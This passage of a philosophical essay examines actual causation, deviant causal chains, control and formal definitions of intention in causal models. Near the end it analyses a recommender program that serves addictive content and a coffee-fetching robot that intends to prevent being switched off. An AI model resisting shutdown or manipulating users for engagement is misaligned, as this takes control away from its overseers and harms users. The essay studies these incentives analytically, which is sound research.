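Suzy throws, so Billy doesn't, and the bottle shatters. If we intervene to set ST to 0 (Suzy doesn't throw), the second equation sets BT to 1 (Billy throws), and BS is still 1 (the bottle shatters). The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so on the plain test her throw isn't a cause. Billy never threw, so he didn't cause it either.

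Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a definition of actual cause to handle such cases. In the version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. If the event had been different, and some set of other variables had kept the values they actually had, the outcome would not have happened. The set may be empty.
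3. The event contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

Suzy's throw meets the first condition because ST and BS are both 1. It meets the second because if we set ST to 0 and hold BT at its actual value of 0, nobody throws and BS is 0. It meets the third because it is a single event, with no smaller part that would meet the first two conditions. Her throw is therefore an actual cause of the shattering. Billy's holding back is not an actual cause, because the bottle would still have shattered if he had thrown.

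Holding BT fixed removes the backup and shows what Suzy's rock did by itself. The equations alone never produce a situation in which neither Suzy nor Billy throws, and a stit tree with a perfectly reliable Billy contains no such history. We can reach it only by intervening on both variables. The third condition keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would together also count as a cause.

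When Suzy and Billy throw at the same time, independently of each other, the two approaches give different answers. In the causal model, the bottle would still have shattered if only Billy had thrown, so Suzy's throw alone isn't an actual cause, and neither is Billy's. The cause is the two throws together, and each throw is part of it. In stit logic, by contrast, each of them sees to it that the bottle breaks. The causal verdict also depends on the choice of variables. If we leave Billy out of the model and record only that the bottle shatters whatever Suzy does, her throw is not even part of a cause.

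The definition of actual cause concerns one particular setting after the fact, so a gust of wind that might have come but didn't is irrelevant. It therefore treats luck in the opposite way from stit logic. A blindfolded Suzy who hits the bottle once in a thousand throws causes it to shatter just as much as an expert does.

### The climber and the driver

Intention doesn't fill this gap, because an agent can intend an outcome, and the intention can be an actual cause of it, without the outcome being attributable to the agent. Davidson gave a well-known example in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand opens. In some versions he only wants to let go, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version he already intends to, so we can't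 dismiss the case by saying that he hadn't made up his mind.

```
N = I    his intention to let go unnerves him
G = N    his grip loosens
R = G    he is rid of the weight
```

Setting I to 0 would also have made N, G and R 0, so the climber's intention is an actual cause of the outcome he intended, and passes even the plain test. But his hand slipped, so the man's fall was not the climber's doing. Philosophers call such a case a deviant causal chain.

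In 1966, Roderick Chisholm described a man who intends to kill his uncle and drives to his uncle's house to do it. The thought agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The intention of the man, whom Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call Louis, caused the death he intended, but the death was an accident.

In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) says that deviance can occur at different points. In basic deviance, something goes wrong between the mental state and the movement. In an example he takes from Alfred Mele, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract someone, but the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks it over. In consequential deviance, the movement goes as intended but something goes wrong afterwards. For example, Jones fires a rifle at a man and misses widely, but the noise makes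 a herd of pigs stampede, and they trample the man to death.

The Stanford Encyclopedia counts Louis's case as consequential deviance, because he performs several ordinary actions on the way to killing his uncle by coincidence. But in the version where his nerves make him lose control, the case contains both kinds of deviance. The swerve resembles the climber's slip, while the pedestrian being his uncle is a coincidence that could also happen to a calm driver. A theory might explain why the coincidence is an accident without explaining the swerve.

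### Causation in the right way

Davidson's condition that an intention must cause an action "in the right way" fits every case, but only because we decide which cases are accidents before we apply it. Davidson doubted that we could say what the right way is, and suggested that the causal theory gives only necessary conditions for action. Alvin Goldman thought that finding the right way was a task for empirical science. Most later defenders of the theory have accepted that philosophers need to explain what the right way is, and that they can't do so by simply adding that the agent must be in control.

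In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it is happening, and that causal theorists are mistaken to look instead at what happened before it. He describes a driver coasting downhill who is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. The driver is still guiding the car, even though gravity moves it, because he is ready to intervene if it strays.

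This works well for the climber. Once his hand starts to open, he can't close it, so he isn't guiding it. If he could close it but felt the rope moving and let it run, we would say he was letting go from that point on, which also seems right. But Frankfurt's account doesn't help with the pigs, because Jones guides his finger and his rifle throughout, and events depart from his plan only after he has fired. It also leaves "guidance by the agent" unexplained. Frankfurt notes that people don't guide their pupils when they adjust to the light, so a mechanism inside a person that keeps a movement on course isn't enough for the person to be guiding it.

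Christopher Peacocke (1979) and John Bishop (1989) required the movement to be sensitive to what the agent intends. If the climber had intended to open his hand slowly, or only halfway, his nervousness would have opened it in the same way. In a deliberate release, his hand would have opened slowly or halfway, as he intended. We can extend the idea to outcomes. If Jones had aimed two yards to the left, the noise would still have stampeded the pigs in the same way. If Louis had been on his way to kill his aunt, his agitation might still have led him to run over his uncle.

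Sensitivity therefore deals with both kinds of deviance in these examples, but it isn't enough in others. Suppose a scientist reads a patient's intentions from her brain and decides to stimulate her muscles to match. The movement of the patient's arm is sensitive to every detail of what she intends, but it seems to be the scientist's doing. Peacocke didn't count a movement as the agent's action if the causal chain behind it passes through another person's decisions. Bishop thought this too strict, since a helper might only be replacing a damaged nerve. He asked instead whether feedback about the movement returns to the agent. Sensitivity also comes in degrees, and neither the examples nor the idea itself settles how much is needed.

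More recently, Wayne Wu, whose account Shepherd discusses, has used psychology to try to explain what the right way is. An agent usually has many things in view and many possible responses to each. Wu calls this the "many-many problem" and holds that an agent acts only by solving it, by settling on one target and one response. The intention gives some options more weight, and attention then selects among them. This would explain why the climber doesn't act, since his hand opens without any such selection. But Jones's attention selected its target and his finger responded as it should, so selection can't explain why the death was an accident.

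### Control as repeatable success

When a success looks lucky, we ask whether the agent could do it again, and Shepherd's solution starts from that question. In his example, Frankie, a hopeless batter who has never hit a home run, tries to hit one by shutting his eyes and swinging hard. The ball just clears the fence, so his intention to hit a home run has caused exactly that result. To find out how much control he had, we vary the circumstances slightly, making the ball a little faster or an inch higher, or Frankie's muscles a little more tired. If he hits a home run in only one of a thousand such cases, he had hardly any control over the original hit.

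Shepherd measures an agent's control as a success rate across a suitable set of circumstances. The set has to be large enough that adding more cases barely changes the rate, and we have to specify what stays fixed across the circumstances and what varies. The rate also depends on what we count as success. If a darts player hits the bullseye 11 times in 100 throws, lands within an inch of it 46 times and lands within five inches 82 times, each figure measures the player's control by a different standard.

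This measures control in general, whereas deviance concerns one occasion. Shepherd therefore starts from what actually happened and builds a set of similar circumstances around it. He imagines Tormund, who is anxious but well rested. If we hold only his anxiety fixed, he usually does badly, and if we hold only his rest fixed, he usually does well. To judge what he did today, we must hold both fixed, along with anything else that affects his performance. Behaviour in service of a plan is then caused non-deviantly if:

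- it matches the plan about as closely as the agent's behaviour normally does in such circumstances;
- the causal route it took leads to that degree of match often enough in such circumstances;
- the plan was among its causes.

Frankie's home run fails the first condition. The trampling fails the second, because frightening pigs with a rifle rarely kills the person the shooter was aiming at. The death of Louis's uncle also fails the second, because drivers who lose control of their cars rarely hit the one person they set out to kill. Shepherd's account therefore deals well with consequential deviance.

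The climber is a harder case for Shepherd's account. Suppose his hand always opens when the thought of letting go frightens him. His intention then leads reliably to the outcome. Shepherd can reply that control must also be flexible. If the rope had caught round his wrist, a climber letting go on purpose would have twisted free, but the spasm would not have freed him. And if he planned to wait until the other man had found a foothold, the spasm would not match his plan. But suppose he plans only to open his hand, and nothing in circumstances like these would call for an adjustment. A reliable spasm then seems to meet all three conditions. Frankfurt's account gives the better answer here, because the climber still can't stop his hand from opening.

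"Often enough" is also vague. Shepherd mentions that 40 per cent is a great success rate for three-point shots in a basketball game. A beginner who aims carefully and uses the right technique might make one in fifty. When the ball goes in, she is lucky, but not in the way Frankie was, and many people would say she scored intentionally. Since Shepherd treats control as a matter of degree, he can allow that her shot was partly her doing and partly luck. That seems a sensible view of most human success, but it leaves no sharp boundary between doing and luck.

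### Intention without a separate cause

Some philosophers think this search is a mistake. According to Shepherd, Ezio Di Nucci takes deviant chains as a symptom of a deeper fault in causal theories of action, and Timothy Williamson writes as though the problem had already defeated those theories. Others hold that the agent, rather than any event in the agent's mind, causes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the objection that this view doesn't explain what an agent's control consists in. It is true that the climber himself didn't cause his hand to open, but that is the verdict we wanted to explain.

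Anscombe's followers avoid the problem differently, because they never treated an intention as a separate event that causes a movement. If we ask the climber Anscombe's question "Why?" as his grip loosens, he will say that he isn't letting go and that his hand has slipped. He discovers this by feeling the rope run, whereas a man who lets go deliberately knows what he is doing without having to find out. The question doesn't apply to the slip, so we needn't ask how his wish led to it.

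How clear this difference is depends on what counts as finding out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people also learn about their deliberate movements through bodily sensation, and asks why this shouldn't count as a kind of inner observation. A follower of Anscombe could grant that the climber would need sensation in either case, but still insist that he could explain the release by giving his reason only if it was deliberate.

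The order Anscombe finds among an action's descriptions also helps with the case of the pigs. Jones is pulling the trigger to fire the rifle, firing it to hit the man, and hitting the man to kill him. But "hitting the man" never becomes true, so the series breaks off before the death. Suppose instead that the bullet misses, bounces off a wall and then a kettle, and hits the man after all. Every description in Jones's series is then true, and he would have given the same answers as he fired, but the hit was still a fluke. Anscombe's method thus works best for basic deviance, and for consequential deviance when the agent's series of means breaks off. If the series stays intact but the route is freakish, her followers must also say which routes are normal. They also still have to answer Davidson about Larry at the barber's, who had two reasons for going and acted on only one.

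### Two formal replies

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner try to handle the climber without describing the route. On their definition, an agent intended an action only if at least two actions were possible and none had a higher expected utility than the one performed. Someone having an epileptic seizure, for example, doesn't intend it, because he couldn't have done otherwise. They argue that the climber likewise had no alternative when his hand opened, so he didn't intend to let go. If he had stayed calm, he would have had a choice, so he might have let go intentionally at the same moment.

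Suppose that the climber gives a utility of −100 to holding on, since he expects both men to fall, and −40 to letting go. The definition counts letting go as intended if the model contains both options, because letting go has the higher expected utility, but not if letting go is the only option. The utilities and the movement are the same in both cases. The equations don't determine which options to include, and we leave out "hold on" because we already believe that the hand slipped. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly concede that whether a man's action is intended when he has a gun to his head depends on whether the modeller lets him choose to die. Their reply needs independent evidence that an option was closed, such as evidence that the climber couldn't have tightened his grip even if someone had shouted at him, and that is evidence about guidance.

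They use the driver's beliefs to treat his case differently. Suppose Louis assigns a utility of 100 to his uncle's death and −50 to running anyone over, and believes there is a one in ten thousand chance that this pedestrian is his uncle. The expected utility of running the pedestrian over is 0.0001 × 100 − 50 = −49.99, and that of steering clear is 0. He would rather have steered clear, so he didn't intend to run the man over, and he didn't intend his uncle to die in that way.

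Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, reach the same verdict using the agent's own causal model, which may be wrong. They define intention in terms of the outcomes that give an agent its reason to act, and prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and his uncle are separate people, so there is no causal path from running over the pedestrian to his uncle's death. He therefore didn't cause that death intentionally.

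Both treatments explain the coincidence in the driver's case, but not the swerve. Suppose that Louis recognises his uncle a second before his nerves give way. Running him over now has an expected utility of 100 − 50 = 50, and Louis's own model links the pedestrian to his uncle. If the swerve is also a choice between two options in the model, the death counts as intended under either definition, even though his hands slipped on the wheel as before. To avoid this result, we have to say that he had no choice, which again relies on the answer given for the climber.

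The pigs raise a different difficulty for Ward and colleagues. In Jones's own model, his decision to fire causes the bullet to hit the man, which kills him. In the real world, his decision causes the man's death through the pigs. The decision is an actual cause of the death in both models, and the theorem doesn't require the two routes to be the same. We could add that requirement, which would exclude the trampling because the bullet never hit the man. But it would exclude the bullet that bounced off the wall and the kettle only if we included a variable for the bullet's path. No bullet follows exactly the path the shooter pictured, so we would need something like Shepherd's success rates for similar shots to say how far it may stray before a hit becomes a fluke.

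## How can a causal model pick out the intended outcomes?

The two formal definitions mentioned in the climber and nervous driver examples rest on the same idea. An agent intended an outcome if she would have had no reason to act as she did if the outcome had been certain to happen anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow if she would stop on learning that they would grow regardless. Otherwise, she has a different reason.

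Ward and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him, losing the garage is worth −4, and the loss of the car is worth 0. Burning the garage has a utility of 10 − 4 = 6, and leaving it alone has a utility of 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, and he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to collect the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

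An outcome can fail this test even if it pleases Bob. Suppose he dislikes Alice, and the loss of her car is worth 1 to him. Burning the garage is now worth 7. If the loss of the car were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would be worth only 1, so he would still light the fire, and by this test he did not intend to destroy the car. If he valued the garage at 10.5, the fire would be worth only 10 + 1 − 10.5 = 0.5, and guaranteeing the loss of the car would be enough to stop him. In that case he intended to destroy the car as well as to collect the money, which seems right, since he would not have lit the fire without the spite.

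The test also separates the two men at the pump, whose models have the same equations. With a 0.9 probability that the source is poisoned, pumping was worth 8 to the conspirator, who values the deaths at 10, and 2 to the hired man, who values a full cistern at 3. Staying at home was worth 0 to both. Guaranteeing different outcomes changes what staying at home is worth:

| What we guarantee | Staying at home, for the conspirator | Staying at home, for the hired man |
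|---|---|---|
| The clicking | 0 | 0 |
| Water in the cistern | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 3 |
| Whatever deaths pumping would cause | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |

The conspirator intends the water and the deaths, because 9 is more than 8. The hired man intends the water, because 3 is more than 2, but not the deaths. Neither intends the clicking. Guaranteeing the water removes the conspirator's reason to pump, because the other equations still hold and the water still kills the household if the source is poisoned. The test therefore treats means as intended, as well as ends. It also correctly implies that the dental patient doesn't intend her pain, whether or not a friend rings her about an anaesthetic. Even if she were going to be in pain on Thursday anyway, staying at home wouldn't fix her tooth.

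### Two reasons at once

This simple test fails when an agent has more than one reason. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Each death is worth 50 to Louis, and going to jail is worth −200. If planting the bomb gives him a 0.2 chance of going to jail, planting it is worth 50 + 50 − 0.2 × 200 = 60, and abstaining is worth 0.

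If Rufus were certain to die of a heart attack anyway, abstaining would be worth 50 to Louis, and he would still plant the bomb because that would be worth 60. If Rufus were wearing a bomb-proof vest, planting would be worth 50 − 40 = 10, and Louis would still prefer that to the 0 from abstaining. The same holds for Sibella. The simple test therefore implies that Louis intended neither death, although the deaths are all he wanted from the bomb. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, describes a similar problem with a man who blows up his own plane, which is covered by two insurance policies. He would have done it for either payout, so his decision doesn't depend on either one alone.

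The solution is to guarantee several outcomes together. If both Rufus and Sibella were going to die anyway, abstaining would be worth 100 to Louis, and he would have no reason to plant the bomb. Guaranteeing only one death would still leave him a reason, so the smallest set of outcomes that removes it contains both deaths, and he intended both.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner build this into their definitions. Their test for an intended action, which they applied to the climber, asks only whether the agent had a choice and took the best option. For outcomes, they begin by defining what it is to intend to affect a set of variables O. The definition compares her action a with the actions in a reference set, which doesn't include a itself:

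```
By doing a, she intends to affect the variables in O
if there is a set S, containing all of O, such that:

(a) for at least one action b in the reference set,
    EU(a) ≤ EU(b, with every variable in S held at
              the value that a would have given it)

(b) no smaller set inside S meets condition (a)
```

If the outcome of *a* depends on chance, we work out what value each variable would have taken under *a* in each setting, hold the variable at that value in that setting, and then average as usual.

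Condition (b) excludes side effects from the intended outcomes. Suppose that Louis wants only Rufus dead, which is worth 100 to him, and is indifferent to Sibella. Guaranteeing both deaths removes his reason to act, but so does guaranteeing Rufus's death alone, so the set of both deaths fails condition (b) and Sibella's death was not intended. This result depends on (b) covering every smaller set. Ashton restates (b) to cover only the smaller sets that contain O. Read literally, this version would make Louis intend Sibella's death, because guaranteeing both deaths is enough to stop him and guaranteeing hers alone isn't. That can't be what Ashton wants, since he uses the definition to show that a bomber did not directly intend a side effect.

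### Which value did the agent want?

Knowing that an agent intended to affect a variable doesn't tell us which value they wanted it to take. Suppose a surgeon removes a tumour from a patient who will certainly die without the operation and has a 0.3 chance of surviving it. The patient dies. If survival is worth 100 to the surgeon and the act of operating subtracts 5, operating is worth 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25. If the patient were guaranteed the same outcome without the operation as with it, not operating would be worth 30, so she would prefer not to operate. She therefore intended to affect whether the patient lives. But she didn't intend the death, even though her operation caused it.

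Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with this by adding conditions about the value:

```
By doing a, she intends to bring about O = o if:

(a) she intends to affect O by doing a
(b) she thinks it possible that a will lead to O = o
(c) of all the values she thinks a might give O,
    none has a higher expected utility than o
```

Survival meets all of these conditions and death fails (c), so the surgeon intended survival. Under this definition, an outcome can be intended even if it doesn't happen, which suits a legal system that punishes failed attempts.

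But condition (c) is demanding. Someone who buys a lottery ticket with a top prize of $5 million might be happy with anything over $10,000, but only the top prize satisfies the condition. Likewise, a surgeon might be happy to give a patient ten more years, even though a complete cure would be better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge this, and add that in such cases we tend to say the agent "hopes" for the outcome. It sounds odd, for example, to say that somebody intends to win the lottery.

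An intended outcome need not be likely, despite that last observation about language. A sniper who takes a shot with a one per cent chance of hitting someone clearly intends to kill him. Ward and colleagues follow the legal literature in requiring only that an intended outcome be foreseeable, because otherwise people could commit speculative crimes freely. The ticket buyer and the sniper have the same structure of beliefs and utilities, so no definition built only from these can count the killing as intended and the prize as merely hoped for. I think the difference probably involves control, which their definition doesn't measure.

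### Compared with what?

The reference set can change which outcomes count as intended, even when everything else stays the same. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a philanthropist, Daniel, is choosing which programme to fund. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1.

| Option | Schools | Clinics | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 |
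| Programme 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 + 5 − 1 = 6 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Daniel chooses programme 1, which is worth 8. Suppose the reference set contains both of the other options. If we guarantee the five schools, programme 2 is worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is more than programme 1. If we guarantee the four clinics instead, programme 2 is worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, and doing nothing is worth 4. Guaranteeing the schools alone therefore removes his reason to choose programme 1, and the definition implies that he intended to support schools but not clinics. Now suppose the reference set contains only doing nothing. That option is worth 5 if we guarantee the schools, 4 if we guarantee the clinics, and 9 if we guarantee both. Only guaranteeing both removes his reason, so the definition implies that he intended to support both.

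Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard the first verdict as a mistake and conclude that the reference set should not always contain every alternative. But both verdicts make sense as answers to Anscombe's question "Why?" once we specify the alternative in the question. If we ask Daniel why he chose programme 1 rather than programme 2, he will mention only the schools, because programme 2 has more clinics. If we ask why he chose it rather than keeping his money, he will mention both the schools and the clinics.

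Another example fits this reading well. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend instead of one that pays the same and pleases his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2, and working −1. Compared with not working, he intends to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

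A court, or anyone else attributing an outcome, usually asks what someone intended without saying which alternative actions to compare. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing the action with a default, such as doing nothing or doing what everyone expected, and sometimes with what society considers the moral choice. These alternatives form the reference set. In one case, an agent can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin his new shoes, or save George, which wouldn't. Each life is worth 10 to him, the shoes are worth 10.5 and either rescue subtracts 1, so he saves George for a value of 9 rather than the other two for 8.5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the model shows that he intended to save George but misses the most damning fact, that he also intended to spare his shoes. Adding the option of saving Tom and Jim reveals that intention, because he would have saved them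 had the shoes been safe.

Ties between actions cause a further problem. The dental patient picked one of two equally good dentists. If the reference set includes going to the other dentist, that alternative is already as good as what she did. The smallest set of outcomes we need to guarantee is therefore empty, and the definition implies that she didn't intend to affect anything, even her tooth. We have to leave the other dentist out of the reference set or compare her visit with each alternative separately.

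### Means, ends and the choice of variables

The modeller also has to choose the variables, and this choice can decide whether a death counts as a means or a side effect. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. The agent would pull the lever even if the man were going to survive, so the agent doesn't intend the death. In the loop version, the side track rejoins the main track before the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model this version with separate variables for the trolley hitting the man, the man dying and the trolley stopping.

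Suppose each death has a utility of −1. Pulling the lever is worth −1, and leaving it alone is worth −5. If the trolley were going to hit the man anyway, it would stop, and leaving the lever alone would also be worth −1. The agent therefore intends the trolley to hit the man. If we guarantee only that the man dies, leaving the lever alone is worth −6 because the trolley still kills the other five, so the agent doesn't intend him to die.

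If the model has a single variable for being hit and dying, however, guaranteeing its value stops the trolley, so the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this model suits an agent who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. The rule is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on how finely the agent distinguishes events, which may be hard to establish and easy to lie about.

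The definition can miss ends in a similar way. Suppose a student studies for an exam. The effort is worth -1 to her, but it leads to good grades, which are worth 10 and also get her a job worth another 10, so studying is worth 19 overall. If she were going to get the job anyway, not studying would be worth only 10, because her grades would be poor. If she were going to get the grades anyway, they would also get her the job, and not studying would be worth 20. Guaranteeing the grades alone is enough to remove her reason to study, and the definition requires the smallest set of outcomes that does this, so it excludes the job. By this definition, she intends the grades but not the job, although she wants the job just as much.

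Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair the example by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, which she now values instead of the grades. The grades become only a means to the accomplishment and the job. Guaranteeing both the accomplishment and the job removes her reason to act, but guaranteeing either alone doesn't, so she now counts as intending the job. This gives the right verdict, but a modeller would only think of adding the variable after noticing that the original verdict was wrong.

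### Guarantees in some settings only

Ward and colleagues keep the idea of guaranteeing a smallest set of outcomes but replace the rule that an intended value must be the best one. They use a structural causal influence model, which has three types of variable. Chance variables have equations, as in the models above. A decision variable has no equation until the agent supplies one by choosing a policy. The policy may depend on whatever the agent observes before deciding. Utility variables are numbers whose sum the agent tries to maximise. Because utility is a variable in the model, we can see which outcomes affect it. The model normally represents the world as the agent believes it to be.

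In this framework, an agent intends an outcome in particular settings. Ward and colleagues' example is a spy who sends enemy submarines signals that lead them into minefields. He intends them to go east when the minefield is in the east and west when it is in the west. If a signal never arrives and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, he didn't intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever signal he had sent.

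To express this, they limit each guarantee to a chosen set of settings, and call the result a contextual intervention:

```
value of Y  =  the value the agent's own policy would give it,
                   in the chosen settings
            =  whatever its ordinary equation gives,
                   in every other setting
```

An agent following a policy p then intentionally causes the value that O takes in a setting e if we can find a set of variables that includes O, a set of settings for each of these variables, and an alternative policy q from the reference set such that:

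1. e is one of the settings chosen for O;
2. q would be at least as good as p if each of the variables, in the settings chosen for it, were guaranteed to take the value that p would give it;
3. no smaller choice of variables or settings would be enough.

For the surgeon, we need to guarantee the patient's fate only in the settings where the operation works. In the others the patient dies with or without surgery, so a guarantee there changes nothing, and condition 3 excludes it. The surgeon therefore intended survival and not death, and we can conclude this without asking which outcome was best. The same reasoning applies to outcomes that are good but not ideal. Suppose that the operation has a 0.1 chance of a cure worth 100 and a 0.2 chance of a remission worth 50, and still lowers utility by 5. Operating is worth 10 + 10 − 5 = 15. Not operating is worth 10 if we guarantee only the cure or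 only the remission, and 20 if we guarantee both. The surgeon therefore intentionally causes whichever of the two occurs. On the older definition, she intended only the cure.

However, the new definition also has an odd consequence, because the smallest choice of settings depends on how finely the model divides them. In the earlier example, the surgeon has a 0.3 chance of saving the patient, and operating is worth 25. Suppose that the operation works in an ordinary setting with probability 0.28 and in an unusual one with probability 0.02. Guaranteeing survival in the ordinary setting makes not operating worth 28, which is already enough, so if the patient survives in the unusual setting, the definition implies that the surgeon didn't intentionally save him. But if we divide the ordinary setting into fourteen settings of 0.02 each, any thirteen of the fifteen settings are enough and no twelve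 are, so the unusual setting can be one of the thirteen. The definition then implies that the surgeon saved him intentionally, although nothing about the surgeon or the patient has changed.

Because condition 2 needs only one alternative policy, we can also compare Daniel's choice with each of his other options in turn. Comparing it with doing nothing shows that he intended both schools and clinics, and including programme 2 in the reference set doesn't change that. The patient with two dentists is no longer a problem either, as long as staying at home is also in the set. But adding alternatives can now only add intentions. Suppose a man walks to a shop for milk when he could have jumped off a bridge. Jumping would be as good as walking to the shop only if we guaranteed both the milk and his survival. If jumping is in the reference set, he therefore counts as having walked to the shop with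 the intention of staying alive, so someone still has to leave out the irrelevant alternatives.

### The user who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues use a content recommender, a program that selects videos to keep a user watching, to show where the two definitions differ. The user prefers comedy or drama, each with probability 0.5, and the program can infer which. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches if the content is addictive or matches the preference, and the program gets a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Always matching the user's preference and always showing addictive content are equally good policies.

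Suppose the program always shows addictive content. This policy is worth 1, while always showing comedy is worth 0.5, because users who prefer drama don't watch comedy. The comedy policy would also be worth 1 if those users were guaranteed to watch. Users who prefer comedy watch under both policies, so we don't need to guarantee that they watch. Compared with always showing comedy, the program therefore intentionally causes users who prefer drama to watch. Likewise, it intentionally causes users who prefer comedy to watch when the alternative is always showing drama. Matching each user's preference is also worth 1, so if we compare the addictive policy only with that one, no guarantee is needed to make them equally good, and the program intended nothing by preferring addictive content.

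Now suppose that users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which earns the program more than any waking user does, and that nothing it shows makes this more or less likely. We can give sleep a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 5, leaving 0.4 for each preference:

| Setting | Chance | Addictive content | Always comedy | Always comedy, if drama users are guaranteed to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
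| Prefers comedy | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prefers drama | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asleep | 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility | | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Guaranteeing that drama users watch is again enough. Sleeping users earn the program the same amount under either policy, so condition 3 excludes them from the smallest choice of settings. The program therefore doesn't intentionally cause an app to run all night.

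On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends to affect how long users watch. But the watch time it intends must be the best possible one, which occurs when a user sleeps through the night with the app on. The definition therefore implies that the program intends the one outcome it can't influence and doesn't intend the viewing it actually gains from users who are awake.

A defender of the older definition could use two variables, one for viewers who are awake and another for apps left on overnight. The program's choice affects only the first, and the best value of that variable is a user who watches, so the definition then gives the right answer. But this again depends heavily on choosing good variables. The newer definition gets this example right without splitting the variable, although it depends on how we divide the settings, which is a similar weakness.

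### Intended outcomes and their causes

The sleeping user illustrates the theorem mentioned with the nervous driver, which links intentionally causing an outcome to actual causation in the agent's own model. In the main step of their proof, Ward and colleagues suppose that the outcome in setting e is among those we have to guarantee. If the alternative policy had led to the same outcome in e, guaranteeing it there would have made no difference, and condition 3 would have excluded e. So the alternative must lead to a different outcome in e, which means that in the agent's own model, the outcome would not have happened if the agent had decided differently.

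This is the plain counterfactual test, which is stricter than actual causation. In the earlier example, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle while Billy waits, certain to throw if she doesn't. Her throw is an actual cause of the shattering, because we can hold fixed that Billy didn't throw. But if she knows about Billy, the bottle shatters in her own model whatever she does, so she doesn't intentionally cause it to shatter. This verdict is defensible, because someone who knows that the bottle will break anyway needs some other reason to throw, such as wanting the rock that breaks it to be hers. If Suzy doesn't know about Billy, the shattering depends on her throw in her model, and she can intend it.

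Two other results let us rule out some intentions without any numbers. We can draw the model as a graph with an arrow from each variable to those that depend directly on it. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, a path of arrows must run from its decision through the outcome to its utility. In the garage case, a path runs from Bob's decision through the insurance payment to his utility. There is an arrow from his decision to Alice's car, but none from the car to his utility, because he doesn't care about it.

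A path doesn't prove that the agent intended the outcome. If Bob felt bad about the car, there would be a path through the car to his utility, but he still wouldn't have burned the garage in order to destroy the car. Ward and colleagues prove only that wherever such a path exists, some choice of equations and probabilities would make the outcome intended. The graph is most useful to someone designing a system, who can look for unwanted paths and remove them before knowing exactly what the system will value or how likely each outcome is.

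The same condition on paths applies to an "instrumental control incentive", which Tom Everitt and colleagues defined earlier. An agent has this incentive if controlling a variable, as a means to something else, would affect how well it does. Unlike intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for the policy it actually chose, the incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain or lose from that control.

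Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off until it has finished. Suppose the coffee adds 10 to the robot's utility and each step subtracts 1, so fetching it yields 7 and doing nothing yields 0. If only the first two steps were guaranteed, a robot that did nothing would be switched off and the coffee wouldn't get made, so doing nothing would still yield 0. If all three were guaranteed, the coffee would get made anyway and doing nothing would yield 10, more than the 7 from fetching it. The robot therefore intends each step, including staying switched on. It resists being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee, even though being switched off doesn't directly affect its utility.

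### What the definitions take for granted

Both definitions require utilities for situations that can't occur. To find out whether Bob intended to collect the insurance, we needed the utility of his being paid when the garage had never burned, although his insurer wouldn't pay without a fire. Ashton asks whether an agent should get the utility of a payout in such an impossible case, and whether a utility function that covers such cases already contains causal information.

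The answer seems easy for money, but it is harder for a runner who wants to finish a marathon. If being at the finish line would be just as good had a taxi taken her there, she ran in order to reach the finish line. Otherwise she ran for something else, perhaps to have covered the distance on foot. Whoever assigns a utility to the taxi ride has already decided what she was running for, so applying the definition only draws out the consequences of that decision.

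People also rarely have complete utilities and probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge this, and doubt whether maximising expected utility is always the right rule. They suggest trying their definitions with a set of probabilities, or with other rules such as choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Model-free programs, like the robot that learned to turn left, pose a more serious problem. Ashton and Franklin point out that such a program has no model with which to judge whether an outcome is possible, so the subjective definition can't be applied to it. Ward and colleagues also offer a definition based on behaviour, which doesn't require access to an agent's beliefs.

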